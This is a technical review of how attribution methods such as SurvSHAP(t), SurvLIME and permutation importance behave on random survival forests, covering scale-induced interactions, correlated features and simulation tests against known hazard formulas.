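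Trees allow faster exact calculations. The path-dependent algorithm by Wettenstein and colleagues also computes pairwise interactions, 4 to 58 times as fast as TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor. For boosted Cox models, these interactions are on the log-hazard scale. For comparisons with background people, *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) derives exact interactions in time proportional to the number of tree nodes for each pair. The paper applies this method to trees that imitate slower models, but a survival tree takes the same form once the analyst fixes a patient and one background person.

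These shortcuts do not work for the logarithm of a survival forest's H(t), because that logarithm is not an average over trees. Checking for interactions on the log scale therefore requires the slower sampling methods.

### What carries over to a survival forest

The finding that survival probabilities show interactions even when the log-hazard has none applies to every model, including a random survival forest. The rest of the theory is less certain to apply to a forest, because it assumes multiplicative hazards and a forest does not. The simulations did not include a forest.

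Averaging cumulative hazards over trees can itself create an interaction on the log scale. Suppose one tree splits only on A and another only on B, with the four groups from the example equally common. Each tree has two leaves, with H of about 0.24 and 0.83. Averaging the trees gives 0.24 for people with neither feature, 0.53 for people with one and 0.83 for people with both. The contrast is zero on the H scale, where the true value is 0.9, and −0.37 on the log scale, where the true value is zero. Trees that split on both features reduce this distortion, but some of it may remain if the forest considers few features at each node or has shallow trees.

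Another problem is that a forest predicts H(t), not the hazard. The logarithms of the two behave alike only if effects are constant over time. Suppose a treatment halves the hazard in year 1 and doubles it in year 2, while a risk factor multiplies the hazard by 5 in year 1 and has no effect in year 2. Treatment and risk factor do not interact on the log-hazard scale in either year. The table shows the hazard accumulated by each group:

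| | Year 1 | Year 2 | H after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Treatment only | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Risk factor only | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

The contrast in ln H after two years is −0.51. There appears to be a crossover, with the treatment harming people without the risk factor and helping people with it. Computing the contrast for each year from the logarithm of the hazard accumulated within that year gives zero in both years.

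Langbein and colleagues applied SurvSHAP-IQ to two random survival forests, both on the survival scale. The first forest predicts the time to AIDS or death from four features in 1,151 patients with HIV and has an out-of-bag C-index of 0.723. They found a strong interaction between CD4 count, a measure of immune function, and the Karnofsky score, which rates how well a patient manages daily life. They suggest that a Cox model might benefit from including it. But these are also the forest's two most important features, so a model without interaction terms would tend to show its largest survival-scale interaction for the same pair. Testing the product term in a Cox model would show whether the interaction is more than an effect of the scale.

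The second forest uses 76 features, 70 of them gene activities, to predict breast cancer survival in 144 patients. None of the 2,850 pairwise interactions ranked among the 76 most important terms, which the paper takes as support for an additive Cox model. This makes a single dominant interaction in the forest unlikely, but many small ones could still add up. With only 144 patients, the forest may also have failed to learn interactions that exist. *Survival Forests under Test* (2019) similarly found that its models of data on ALS, a fatal nerve disease, needed no interactions, and attributes this mostly to the weak signal in the data.

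### Checking an interaction

An analyst who finds an interaction in a forest's survival predictions can start by computing the same pairwise term on other scales. The closest substitute for the log-hazard is the logarithm of the increase in H over an interval, such as one year. Each interval needs enough deaths that the increase is never zero. If the interaction disappears on this scale, the survival scale probably caused it. If it remains, tree averaging could still be the cause.

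An analyst can fit a Cox model without interactions to the same data and apply SurvSHAP-IQ to its survival predictions to see how large an interaction the scale produces for these patients. To account for tree averaging as well, the analyst can simulate outcomes from the Cox model, grow a forest on them with the original settings, and apply SurvSHAP-IQ to that forest. An interaction in the original forest deserves attention if it is clearly larger than the one in the forest grown on simulated outcomes, or has the opposite sign.

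Langbein and colleagues also check whether patients with the same value of a feature get the same attribution, as they should if the feature acts independently of the others. *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model* (2022) proves that this holds for boosted trees on the scale where the effects add up. In the eye cancer model and the HIV forest, attributions varied among patients with similar feature values, and the variation shrank once the researchers added pairwise terms.

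On the survival or H scale, however, adding pairwise terms shrinks this spread even if the log-hazard contains no interaction. In the four-group example, the Shapley value of A on the H scale is 0.49 for people with both features and 0.26 for people with A only. Adding the pairwise term makes A's individual effect 0.375 in both groups, so the spread disappears. On the log scale, A's value is 0.69 in both groups even without the pairwise term. The check can therefore identify real interactions only on the log scale, where a large spread that shrinks after adding pairs is evidence that the model uses the features jointly.

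Two other tools are available but do not replace these comparisons. The 2024 overview by Langbein and colleagues adapts the H-statistic (unrelated to the cumulative hazard) to survival curves. The statistic measures the share of two features' joint effect that their separate partial dependence curves miss, so it equals 1 if the features matter only in combination. Because it uses survival probabilities, it also picks up interactions created by the scale. The randomForestSRC function that *ggRandomForests* demonstrates measures how soon trees split on one feature after splitting on another. The result does not depend on the output scale, but it can suggest an interaction between two strong features whose effects only add up, because a tree has to split on them in sequence either way.

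## Handling correlated features

Suppose that half of the patients smoke, and that 90 percent of smokers but only 10 percent of nonsmokers have stained fingers. Smoking shortens survival and stained fingers do not, but both are associated with early death in the data. At a node where the random candidate features include stained fingers but not smoking, a tree will often split on stained fingers because they are a good proxy for smoking. The forest may therefore rely on both features, and the explanation depends on which values the attribution method substitutes for a feature it treats as unknown.

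### Marginal and conditional attributions

The marginal choice, used by SurvSHAP(t) and interventional TreeSHAP, draws the unknown features from the whole background sample. If only smoking is known, half of the hybrid smokers have clean fingers, although only 10 percent of real smokers do. The conditional choice draws the unknown features from people who match the patient on the known ones, so 90 percent of the hybrid smokers have stained fingers.

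A forest that splits only on smoking might predict a five-year cumulative hazard H of 1.0 for smokers and 0.2 for nonsmokers, with an average of 0.6. For a patient who smokes and has stained fingers, the marginal choice gives smoking 0.40 and stained fingers zero, because stained fingers never change the prediction. Under the conditional choice, a patient known only to have stained fingers has a 90 percent chance of smoking, so the expected H is 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92. Stained fingers therefore add 0.32 if they are known first and nothing if they are known second. They get the average, 0.16, and smoking gets the remaining 0.24.

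In a second forest, half the trees split only on stained fingers. Their leaves mix smokers and nonsmokers, and H is about 0.88 for stained fingers and 0.26 for clean ones.

| Forest | Choice | Smoking | Stained fingers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits only on smoking | Marginal | 0.40 | 0 |
| Splits only on smoking | Conditional | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Half the trees split on each | Marginal | 0.20 | 0.16 |
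| Half the trees split on each | Conditional | 0.18 | 0.17 |

In the first forest, the conditional choice credits a feature the model never uses. In the second, the marginal choice also credits stained fingers, and this is correct because the forest uses them. If the patient washed off the stains, the forest's prediction would fall from 0.94 to 0.63, but the risk of death would stay the same.

That prediction of 0.63 also shows the weakness of the marginal choice. The true value for smokers with clean fingers is 1.0. The error hardly affects the forest's accuracy because these smokers are only 5 percent of patients, but they make up half of the hybrids when only smoking is known. Campbell and colleagues, who call the marginal choice interventional and the conditional choice observational, note both drawbacks. In their 2026 paper on SurvFD, Langbein and colleagues call marginal attributions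 "true to the model" and conditional ones "true to the data".

### The dependence theorem

In the SurvFD paper, Langbein and colleagues consider a feature that has no effect on the log-hazard but is correlated with one whose effect changes over time. They prove that the first feature's marginal main effect is zero at all times, while its conditional main effect is not. The marginal effect is zero because fixing a feature that does not appear in the log-hazard formula leaves the average over the other features unchanged. Under the conditional choice, fixing the first feature changes the distribution of the correlated one, which can change the average log-hazard.

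The conditional part of the theorem holds only if the average prediction shifts with the useless feature, a condition the theorem omits. If the useless feature predicts only how widely the useful feature varies, and the useful feature has a linear effect, the useless feature's conditional main effect is zero too.

To illustrate the theorem, the researchers simulated a log-hazard of 0.8·x₁·log(t + 1) − 0.4·x₂, with a third feature x₃ that has no effect but is correlated with x₁ at 0.9. The marginal decomposition attributed no effect to x₃. The conditional decomposition showed time-varying effects for all three features, and interactions between them. For the person they examined, with x₁ = −1.265 and x₃ = −0.644, ordinary conditional Shapley values would attribute about 23 percent of x₁'s effect to x₃.

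This test used the true log-hazard, not a fitted model. If a forest splits on x₃, the marginal attribution of x₃ can be nonzero, as in the second forest above.

Correlation can also change marginal attributions when features interact. Langbein and colleagues repeated their ten simulated scenarios with correlations of up to 0.9 between the features. Without interactions, the attributions barely changed. In the linear scenario with a constant interaction between x₁ and x₃, however, the attribution of x₁ for the same person went from −0.53 without correlation to 0.33 at a correlation of 0.9, and the interaction went from −0.72 to −1.59. The hazard formula was the same in both cases. The attributions changed because the average of x₁·x₃ across people equals the correlation between the two features, so the correlation changes the average log-hazard from which the decomposition starts. The decomposition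 subtracts this change from both main effects and adds it to the interaction.

Conditional attributions are also harder to compute because they require estimating the distribution of the unknown features given every subset of known ones. Path-dependent TreeSHAP roughly approximates them by weighting each branch by the share of training samples that follow it. These weights reflect some of the correlation, but the method always gives zero attribution to a feature that no tree uses.

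### Why correlation distorts permutation importance

Shuffling a feature ignores each person's other features, so it is a marginal operation. Suppose that two normally distributed features have a correlation of 0.9. Their standardized values differ by more than 1.34 in about 0.3 percent of real people, but in 34 percent after shuffling. As with partial dependence, the forest then has to make predictions for combinations of values that are very rare in its training data. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) argues that measuring importance therefore requires fitting at least one more model. According to *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026), Shapley values and even ALE curves share the problem, and limiting how far shuffled values can move makes it much easier to identify the truly important features.

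The classic study of what this does to forests is by Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*. They simulated a numerical outcome from twelve features with these coefficients:

| Feature | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | x₆ | x₇ | x₈ to x₁₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 | −5 | −5 | −2 | 0 |

The first four features have pairwise correlations of 0.9, and the others are independent. Permutation importance greatly overrated the correlated features, including x₄, which has no effect. The study traces this to two causes.

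One reason is the way trees grow. The first split considers each feature separately, and x₄ alone predicts the outcome well. Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010) explained why for the same model in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*. A regression on x₄ alone has a coefficient of 0.9 × (5 + 5 + 2) = 10.8, and x₄ has a correlation of 0.79 with the outcome. The correlation is only −0.36 for x₅, which does affect the outcome. When several candidate features were available, the trees used x₃ and x₄ for the first split more often than x₅ and x₆.

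The other cause is that shuffling a feature breaks its links with both the outcome and the other features, so a loss of accuracy can come from either. In an example from Strobl and colleagues, hospitals with more complications seem to have more deaths, but only because hospitals that treat severe cases have more of both. The association disappears among equally ill patients. Shuffling complication rates among all hospitals would not show this, but shuffling them only among hospitals with equally ill patients would.

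### Conditional permutation

Strobl and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure:

1. Choose the features to hold roughly constant, such as all those with a correlation of at least 0.2 with the feature of interest.
2. In each tree, collect the thresholds at which the tree splits these features, and use them to divide all people into cells.
3. Shuffle the feature of interest among the out-of-bag cases within each cell.
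4. Measure the tree's loss of accuracy and average it over the trees.

With this version, x₁ and x₂ scored almost the same as x₅ and x₆, as they should. The scores of x₃ and x₄ fell but remained higher than those of x₇ and x₈, which have coefficients of the same size. One likely reason is that the cells come from a single tree. A tree that splits on stained fingers but never on smoking has no smoking threshold, so the procedure shuffles stained fingers across smokers and nonsmokers.

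The researchers also applied both versions to a classification forest that predicts whether 310 short protein fragments bind to a target. Under conditional permutation, the property *pol3* rose from 11th to 7th place among 104 features, overtaking two that had ranked higher because they were correlated with influential features.

Nicodemus and colleagues studied when this distortion arises by simulating 500 datasets of 2,000 observations each. When no feature affected the outcome, ordinary permutation importance was practically unbiased, even for correlated features. Scores were inflated only when the correlated group included features with real effects, and the inflation shrank as the trees considered more candidates at each split. Conditional permutation had the opposite fault when trees considered three or eight candidates, rating x₅ and x₆ above x₁ and x₂. It was also so slow that the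 researchers could run it on only 500 of the 2,000 observations. They argue that inflated scores can be useful in genetic screening, where a marker's correlation with its neighbors helps to locate the variant that matters.

Correlation can also lower a feature's score because related features mask each other, as *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) describes. Suppose a feature has a near-perfect copy, and half of the trees split on each. If importance is based on the squared error of the forest's averaged prediction, it falls to a quarter of its value without the copy, because halving the forest's reliance on the feature quarters the error from scrambling it. If importance is instead based on each tree's error, averaged over trees, it falls only to half. The studies from 2008 and 2010 used the tree-by-tree version. The original method for survival forests averages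 the trees' predictions before measuring the error, so masking may be stronger there.

### Evidence from survival forests

Apart from the classification example, both studies used regression forests, so neither covers censored data or the C-index. The most direct evidence for survival forests comes from a simulation in *Assessing variable importance in survival analysis using machine learning*. The logarithm of the survival time depended on three features, with coefficients of 0.5, −0.3 and −0.15. A fourth feature had no effect, and its correlation with the first was set to 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. For each setting, the researchers generated 500 datasets of 500 to 3,000 people. They counted how often the fourth feature ranked last under permutation importance from survex and under the paper's own exclusion importance, both based on the Brier score.

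With uncorrelated features, both methods improved as the datasets grew. Exclusion importance did equally well at every correlation, but permutation importance did worse when the correlation was moderate or strong, and at 0.9 it did not improve with more data. The true permutation importance of the fourth feature is zero in every setting, so the errors come from what the forests learned and from the impossible combinations of feature values that shuffling creates. At a correlation of 0.9, the fourth feature has no real effect, but taken alone it has a coefficient of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, three times the size of the weakest real effect.

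Voges and colleagues instead combine the importance of related features. Their measure takes a feature's own importance and adds the importance of every other feature, weighted by how well the two can replace each other in the forest's splits. They included survival forests only in simulations where no feature affected the outcome, and they tested correlated features with a numerical outcome. How well the measure works for correlated features in survival forests is therefore still an open question.

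### Correlation in SurvLIME's neighborhood

The same choice arises when SurvLIME creates neighbors around a patient. The usual sampling varies each feature separately, so a tall patient's neighbor may be taller but lighter than the patient. This matters more when the neighborhood is wider. For two features with a correlation of 0.9, the difference between their standardized values has a standard deviation of 0.45 among real patients. It is 1.41 among survex's neighbors, which vary as widely as the whole dataset, and about 0.62 under SurvLIMEpy's narrower rule for 1,000 patients and five features. Kovalev and colleagues used such a small neighborhood in their simulations that the neighbors would have been plausible even with strongly correlated features.

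One advantage of independent sampling is that the local regression can separate the two coefficients. If the features were as strongly correlated in the neighbors as in real patients, the regression could hardly tell them apart, and the coefficients would change a lot between runs. A small neighborhood with independent sampling avoids both problems, but it may contain too few of the forest's splits to show any effect.

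### Practical checks

An analyst can start by grouping strongly correlated features and treating each group as a single feature. For permutation importance, the analyst shuffles the whole group together, so that each person receives a real combination of values from someone else. For Shapley values, the group becomes one player. In the second forest above, smoking and stained fingers together get 0.36 under either choice. The group may still be correlated with features outside it. *Interpretable machine learning for time-to-event prediction in medicine and healthcare* (2023) applies grouped permutation to survival forests trained on cancer data, with each type of data as a group, and finds that the ranking of the groups changes over the follow-up.

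Refitting can then help separate the features within a group. If the forest loses accuracy without smoking but not without stained fingers, smoking carries information that the stains lack, because it identifies the smokers with clean fingers and the nonsmokers with stained ones. If accuracy falls only when both are missing, the analyst cannot tell from the data which one matters and needs medical knowledge to decide. With many features, it helps to repeatedly remove the weakest one, refit, and recompute the importances. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (2013) found that this leads to small models that predict well. The same paper calls conditional permutation impractical with several hundred features.

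Comparing marginal and conditional attributions shows whether the forest itself uses a feature. If a feature's marginal attribution is zero for everyone but its conditional attribution is clearly nonzero, the feature is only a marker for other features that the forest uses. If both are clearly nonzero, the forest relies on the feature.

Reports should show the correlations between features alongside any importance ranking. *Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit* (2026) fits a survival forest to people's posting habits and plots these correlations alongside its permutation importances. Total posts, posting rate and their logarithms have rank correlations of up to 1.00. A feature and its logarithm put people in the same order, so a tree can form the same groups by splitting on either. Shuffling one leaves the other intact, so a reader who saw only the ranking could badly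 underestimate how much the forest relies on how often people post.

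## Testing attributions on simulated data with known effects

Researchers can be sure of a feature's true effect only in data they have generated themselves. They choose a formula for the hazard, draw event times from it, fit a forest to the simulated patients and check whether the attributions agree with the formula. Most of the evidence that SurvLIME and SurvSHAP(t) work comes from tests on simulated data, but many of those tests did not compare the attributions with the formula.

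### Where a mismatch can arise

A simulation involves three quantities: the effect in the simulator, the effect the forest learned, and the attribution the software reports. Suppose a simulated treatment raises a patient's five-year survival by 10 percentage points compared with the average patient. A forest trained on 300 people learns an effect of only 6 points, and the software, which samples a few feature orders, reports 7. The reported value is 3 points below the simulated effect, but the software overstates the learned effect by 1 point. Sampling more orders would move the result from 7 to 6, further from the simulated effect, while more training data would probably bring it closer. The errors of the forest and the software can also cancel. If the software had reported 10, the result would have matched the simulated effect even though the forest had learned an effect of only 6.

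A test can separate the two errors only if it includes an attribution computed from the simulator's own formula. *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (2026) explains that an analyst can apply attribution methods directly to a risk function that is known or assumed. If the function is unknown, the paper trains a random survival forest and explains the forest. It also states that different attribution methods give the same result for additive functions, so a simple additive simulator is a good place to look for software errors.

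### SurvLIME on two clusters

Kovalev and colleagues tested SurvLIME on two clusters of 1,000 simulated people with five features each. The feature values fill a ball of radius 8, centered on zero in cluster 0 and on (4, −8, 2, 4, 2) in cluster 1. The event times follow a Cox model:

T = √[−ln U / (0.00001 · exp(b·x))],

where U is a random number between 0 and 1. In cluster 0, the second and third features have coefficients of 0.1 and −0.15. In cluster 1, the second and fifth have coefficients of −0.15 and −0.1. All other coefficients are practically zero.

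The researchers trained models on 900 people from each cluster and explained predictions for the other 100. When the model being explained was itself a Cox model, they could compare SurvLIME's coefficients with both the fitted model's coefficients and the simulator's:

| Training data | People explained | Error against the fitted Cox model | Error against the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 0 | Cluster 0 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
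| Cluster 1 | Cluster 1 | 0.038 | 0.048 |
| Both | Cluster 0 | 0.023 | 0.089 |
| Both | Cluster 1 | 0.014 | 0.065 |

These figures must be typical errors per coefficient, not total distances, because the true coefficient vectors of the two clusters are 0.31 apart and no single Cox model could be within 0.09 of one and 0.07 of the other.

A Cox model trained on both clusters has to fit one set of coefficients to data generated with two. SurvLIME closely reproduced the Cox model's coefficients but missed the simulator's by 0.065 to 0.089, nearly the size of the smaller real effects. Kovalev and colleagues also conclude that SurvLIME accurately explained a model that was itself wrong about the data.

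The error against the fitted model was more than twice as large in cluster 1 as in cluster 0. The missing intercept in SurvLIME's formula would produce an error of about this size. At the center of cluster 1, b·x is 1.0, and the cluster's baseline curve already includes this amount. Without an intercept, the fit can correct for it only by shifting the coefficients. The total shift is about 1.0 divided by the length of the feature vector, 10.2, which comes to 0.044 per coefficient. The second feature's coefficient would be about −0.07 instead of −0.15, and the fifth feature would wrongly look stronger. The paper's plots show much closer agreement than this, which is inconsistent with the table.

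For a forest of 250 trees, Kovalev and colleagues measured only how closely the surrogate's cumulative hazard curve matched the forest's. They argue that comparing the coefficients with the simulator's would be incorrect, because SurvLIME explains the forest's output and not the training data. That is a good reason not to attribute the forest's errors to SurvLIME. But the match between the curves, which they call perfect, does not show that the coefficients are right, for the reason given earlier. The mixed clusters would have been an informative test, because a forest can learn different effects in different regions. SurvLIME should then produce different coefficients in clusters 0 and 1, but Kovalev and colleagues did not check this.

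The paper discusses the forest's coefficients in only one simulation, where the training sets had 10 to 40 people. The coefficients varied greatly from one training set to the next. Kovalev and colleagues attribute this to the forest, whose predictions change greatly when it has so little data. This is plausible, but the random choice of neighbors could also contribute. Explaining the same forest several times would show how much it does.

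The Cox model did poorly on such small samples too. With 10 training cases, its C-index was 0.444, worse than guessing, and SurvLIME's error against the Cox model was 0.231, larger than any of the true coefficients. With 40 cases, the C-index was 0.733 and the error was 0.047. In a separate experiment, the error against the simulator fell from 0.042 to 0.015 as the number of cases rose from 100 to 500.

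Pachón-García and colleagues repeated the design with their package SurvLIMEpy, again explaining only a Cox model. They explained every test case 100 times, with new neighbors each time. The coefficients from a typical run were close to the simulator's and varied little from person to person. The coefficients from each person's worst run were right on average but varied much more, especially in cluster 1.

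They also point out that the simulation handles censoring in an unusual way, labeling a random 10 percent of people as censored at the moment their event would have happened. The number of people at risk is therefore correct at every time, but about 10 percent of the deaths are missing, so the estimated cumulative hazard is about 10 percent too low for everyone. The Cox coefficients are not biased, because the missing deaths are unrelated to the features. But the test is easier than a real study, where people drop out before their event and leave little information about late times.

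### SurvSHAP(t) and an effect that reverses

Krzyziński and colleagues designed their main simulation to contain an effect that changes over time. The hazard for their 1,000 simulated people is

h(t) = h₀(t) · exp[(−0.9 + 0.1t + 0.9 ln t)·x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.2x₃ + 0.1x₄ + 0.000001x₅].

The features x₁ and x₂ are binary, each present in about half of the people. The other three are normally distributed, and x₅ is effectively noise. Each person has an event time, a dropout time drawn between 0 and 24, and an end-of-study time drawn between 11 and 16. The observed time is the earliest of the three, and 33 percent of people are censored.

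By this formula, x₁ lowers the hazard until about time 2 and raises it afterwards. Integrating the hazard shows that the survival curves with and without x₁ do not cross until about time 5, because the higher hazard takes time to cancel the early survival advantage. An attribution of S(t) that changes sign around time 5, rather than time 2, is therefore correct.

The forest had an integrated Brier score of 0.097, compared with 0.167 for a Cox model. The paper describes no separate test set for this experiment, so part of the forest's advantage may come from overfitting the training data. In the plotted example, the forest's attribution for x₁ correctly changes from positive to negative over time, while the Cox model does not capture this reversal.

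### Counting changes of sign

To check whether this holds for everyone, Krzyziński and colleagues calculated the share of people whose attribution for a feature is positive during part of the follow-up and negative during another. They ignored the earliest and latest tenth of the observed times and required each sign to cover at least 5% of the period.

| Feature | Effect on the log-hazard | Forest | Cox model |
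|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | Reverses | 0.954 | 0.000 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 0.127 | 0.000 |
| x₃ | −0.2 per unit | 0.154 | 0.072 |
| x₄ | 0.1 per unit | 0.274 | 0.066 |
| x₅ | Practically none | 0.481 | 0.015 |

The forest's attributions for x₁ change sign for 95 percent of people, which is strong evidence that the forest learned the reversal and that SurvSHAP(t) shows it. But the noise feature x₅ comes second, at 48 percent, because the measure counts sign changes and ignores the size of the attributions. An attribution that drifts from +0.0003 to −0.0002 counts as much as one that goes from +0.12 to −0.07. Deep trees make some splits on noise, so the forest's attributions for x₅ are small random numbers that often change sign.

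The Cox column shows another limit of the measure. Krzyziński and colleagues expect values near zero for a Cox model, because each feature has the same effect at all times. The values are exactly zero for the two yes-or-no features but about 0.07 for x₃ and x₄, probably because the attribution of S(t) can change sign for people with near-average values of these features even when the effect on the hazard is constant.

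Suppose a feature shifts the log-hazard by −0.4, 0 or 0.4 in equal thirds of the population, and no other feature has an effect. When the baseline cumulative hazard H is 0.1, the middle group has a survival probability of 90.5 percent and the population average is 90.0 percent, so the group's attribution is +0.4 percentage points, calculated from unrounded values. When H is 2, the group's survival probability is 13.5 percent and the average is 14.9 percent, so its attribution is −1.4 percentage points. Yes-or-no features have no middle group, which explains their zeros.

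A better measure would also account for the size of a reversal, for example by counting it only if the curve rises above and falls below a band that contains, say, 95 percent of the attributions for noise features. The noise feature x₅ would then score close to zero by construction, and a large reversal like that of x₁ should still count.

### Why the forest spreads the changing effect

Krzyziński and colleagues also observed that the forest assigned part of the changing effect of x₁ to the other features. They consider this expected, because a forest has no formula specifying which feature's effect changes over time and so cannot easily separate the sources. For example, a tree that splits on x₂ before x₁ estimates the curves in each branch from a limited number of people, and the share of people with x₁ differs between branches by chance. The attribution for x₂ then includes some of the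 reversal.

The choice of output could also cause some of the spreading. Langbein and colleagues found in their work on interactions that time-dependence can spread to other features on the survival scale even when the attributions come from the true formula. The experiment with x₁ therefore cannot show how much of the spreading the forest causes. To find out, the researchers could have computed Shapley values from the simulator's own survival function and subtracted them from the forest's.

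### What "ground truth" meant

The paper compares its attributions with "ground-truth" Shapley values. The term is easy to misunderstand, because Krzyziński and colleagues obtained these values by explaining the same fitted model again with a larger background sample of 10,000 newly simulated people instead of the original dataset. At each time, they computed the correlation between the two sets of attributions across features and averaged it over people. This average stayed between about 0.98 and 1 for both models.

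This shows that a background of 1,000 people was large enough, but not that the attributions match the hazard formula. The comparison does not use the simulator's effects, so a model that had learned nothing correct could score just as well. The Cox model also scored above 0.98, although it cannot represent the reversal of x₁.

The researchers also divided the error in each feature's attribution by the attribution's size. Apart from the noise feature in the Cox model, this relative error was largest for x₁. They suspect that features with changing effects need a larger background sample. The division may also be responsible, because the true attribution of x₁ passes through zero at about time 5, where even a tiny error becomes a large relative error. The researchers say that dividing by values close to zero made the noise feature's relative error in the Cox model too large for the plot.

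Anokhina and colleagues use the term similarly in their test of DynSHAP, the method for repeated measurements. Their reference values are Shapley values of the trained neural network, with unknown features drawn from the distributions that generated the data. They simulated 2,000 patients with four features, including a biomarker with a log-hazard coefficient of 2.5 and a noise feature with a coefficient of zero. They used these coefficients to generate the data, but measured error by comparing the explanation with the network.

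The random numbers used as a control in that test give a baseline for judging the errors. For one network, the regression version had a root mean square error of 0.0064, not much lower than the 0.0077 for the random numbers. The mean absolute error separated the two more clearly, at 0.0019 and 0.0061. Many of the true attributions in such tests are close to zero, so a small error alone is weak evidence that a method is accurate.

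### Comparing the two methods' rankings

Krzyziński and colleagues also compared SurvSHAP(t) with SurvLIME on Kovalev and colleagues' two clusters. They used each method to rank the features for each person, then compared the rankings with a reference derived from a fitted Cox model. To measure agreement, they used a version of Kendall's rank correlation that gives more weight to the top of the ranking and equals 1 for identical rankings.

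| Data | SurvLIME | SurvSHAP(t) |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster 0 | 0.763 | 0.917 |
| Cluster 1 | 0.454 | 0.745 |

SurvSHAP(t) did better in both clusters, even though the model was a Cox model, the same form as SurvLIME's surrogate. Both methods did worse in cluster 1, but SurvLIME's performance dropped more. Its missing intercept would have this effect, since the error grows with the distance between the average person and the baseline. Three of the five features in each cluster have practically no effect, so their order in the reference ranking reflects chance errors in the fitted model's coefficients.

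The preprint divides each cluster into training and test sets in a ratio of 9 to 1, but then says that the researchers trained the model on the test sets. Taken literally, this means that the models learned from only 100 people and that the researchers explained predictions for those same people. This is probably a slip, because the experiment follows Kovalev and colleagues' design, which used 900 people per cluster for training. Anyone who wants to rely on these figures can check which people the models were trained on, using the 2023 journal article and the code, data and notebooks that Krzyziński and colleagues posted on GitHub.

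The size of the training set could also explain why the two papers disagree about SurvLIME. Kovalev and colleagues reported that its curves matched the forest's perfectly. On the same type of data, Krzyziński and colleagues found large gaps between SurvLIME's curves and the forest's, but a gap close to zero for SurvSHAP(t). Krzyziński and colleagues wrote their own version of SurvLIME, so differences in the code could also be responsible.

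### Ranking features in the forest

The reference ranking for the forest was permutation importance based on the integrated Brier score, because a forest has no coefficients. Permutation importance and SurvSHAP(t) both replace a person's feature values with those of other people, so they can agree for reasons unrelated to the true effects. SurvLIME measures local slopes instead, which puts it at a disadvantage in this comparison.

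The simulator's coefficients support the reference, permutation importance, on the top two features. In both clusters, it ranked the two features with real effects highest, with the stronger one first. SurvLIME's rankings were close to random. In cluster 0, no feature ranked first for more than 30 of the 100 people, although the two features with real effects should have shared almost all the first places.

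The coefficients also allow a check of SurvSHAP(t) that the paper does not make. In cluster 1, the second feature has a coefficient of −0.15 and the fifth has one of −0.1, so the second contributes more to a person's log-hazard if its distance from the average is more than two thirds of the fifth's. Because the points are spread evenly in all directions, this is true for 63 percent of people. SurvSHAP(t) ranked the second feature first for 63 of the 100 people. This is what a correct method should give, though the exact match is partly luck, because with so few people the count could easily have differed by five in either direction.

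This check also shows why agreement with a global ranking is a poor target for individual explanations. A method that ranked the second feature first for everyone would have matched the global ranking better but been wrong for more than a third of the people.

### Newer simulations

Few newer simulations test attributions for survival forests. In a 2025 paper on neural networks, Langbein and colleagues simulated 10,000 people with one feature that is harmful before time 2 and protective afterwards, two features with constant effects, and one with no effect. Two of the three networks learned the reversal, but the third could not because it assumes proportional hazards. For one of the two successful networks, the attributions again gave part of the changing effect to the other features, which Langbein and colleagues explain in the same way as Krzyziński and colleagues did for the forest. Finding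 the same pattern in two such different models is consistent with some of it coming from the survival scale.

They also ranked five features whose effects on the log-hazard increase in even steps. Across 300 test cases, the rankings from SurvSHAP(t) and the gradient-based GradSHAP(t) were nearly identical and agreed with the simulator, while SurvLIME's differed. This test is better than the one with the forest because it compares the rankings with the known formula. However, the result comes from neural networks trained on thousands of people, and a forest trained on a few hundred could learn much less.

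*Enhancing Visual Interpretability and Explainability in Functional Survival Trees and Forests* (Loffredo, Romano and Maturo, 2025) applies SurvSHAP(t) to a survival forest for people with repeated measurements over time. The method summarizes each person's measurement curve as a set of scores and grows the forest on these scores and ordinary features. The paper tests it on simulated data for 200 or 300 people, 40 percent of whom have the event. The simulation first decides who has the event, then generates different measurement curves for people with and without it. It does not assign each feature a coefficient in a hazard formula, so there is no known effect to compare the attributions with.

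Existing tests also use few features, and the features in the SurvLIME and SurvSHAP(t) experiments with forests are uncorrelated. These tests therefore provide little evidence about the accuracy of attributions for a forest trained on 40 correlated clinical measurements, so an analyst with such data needs a separate test.

### A test for one's own data

The most informative simulation resembles the real study in everything except the outcomes, which the analyst generates from a known formula. It takes eight steps:

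1. Set aside a fifth of the patients for explanation. Draw the simulated training patients from the rest, copying whole rows of feature values so that the correlations stay intact.
2. Add a feature that is a shuffled copy of a real one. It has a realistic distribution but no relation to anything.
3. Write a hazard formula with effects of the size that matter for the study. Include one effect that reverses, and give a coefficient of zero to a real feature that is strongly correlated with an important one.
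4. Generate each event time T by drawing a random number U between 0 and 1 and solving H(T | x) = −ln U.
5. Draw censoring times separately, and record whichever time comes first. Adjust them until the share of censored people matches the real study.
6. Fit a forest with the same settings as in the real analysis, and compute attributions for the patients set aside.
7. Compute the same attributions from the true survival function, with the same background sample and time points.
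8. Repeat steps 1 to 7 about 100 times with new patients and outcomes.

In step 4, a formula like the one Kovalev and colleagues used gives T directly. With U = 0.5 and b·x = 0, T is 263. If a feature doubles the hazard, T falls to 186. When effects change over time, there is usually no such formula, so the software has to add up the hazard numerically and search for the time at which the total reaches −ln U. Krzyziński and colleagues and Anokhina and colleagues both generate their event times this way.

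Giving the correlated feature a zero coefficient in step 3 tests how much the forest relies on a feature that is only a marker, like the stained fingers in the earlier example. The shuffled copy cannot test this. If the correlated feature regularly receives a large attribution, the analyst should expect the same in the real forest and should not interpret such attributions as effects.

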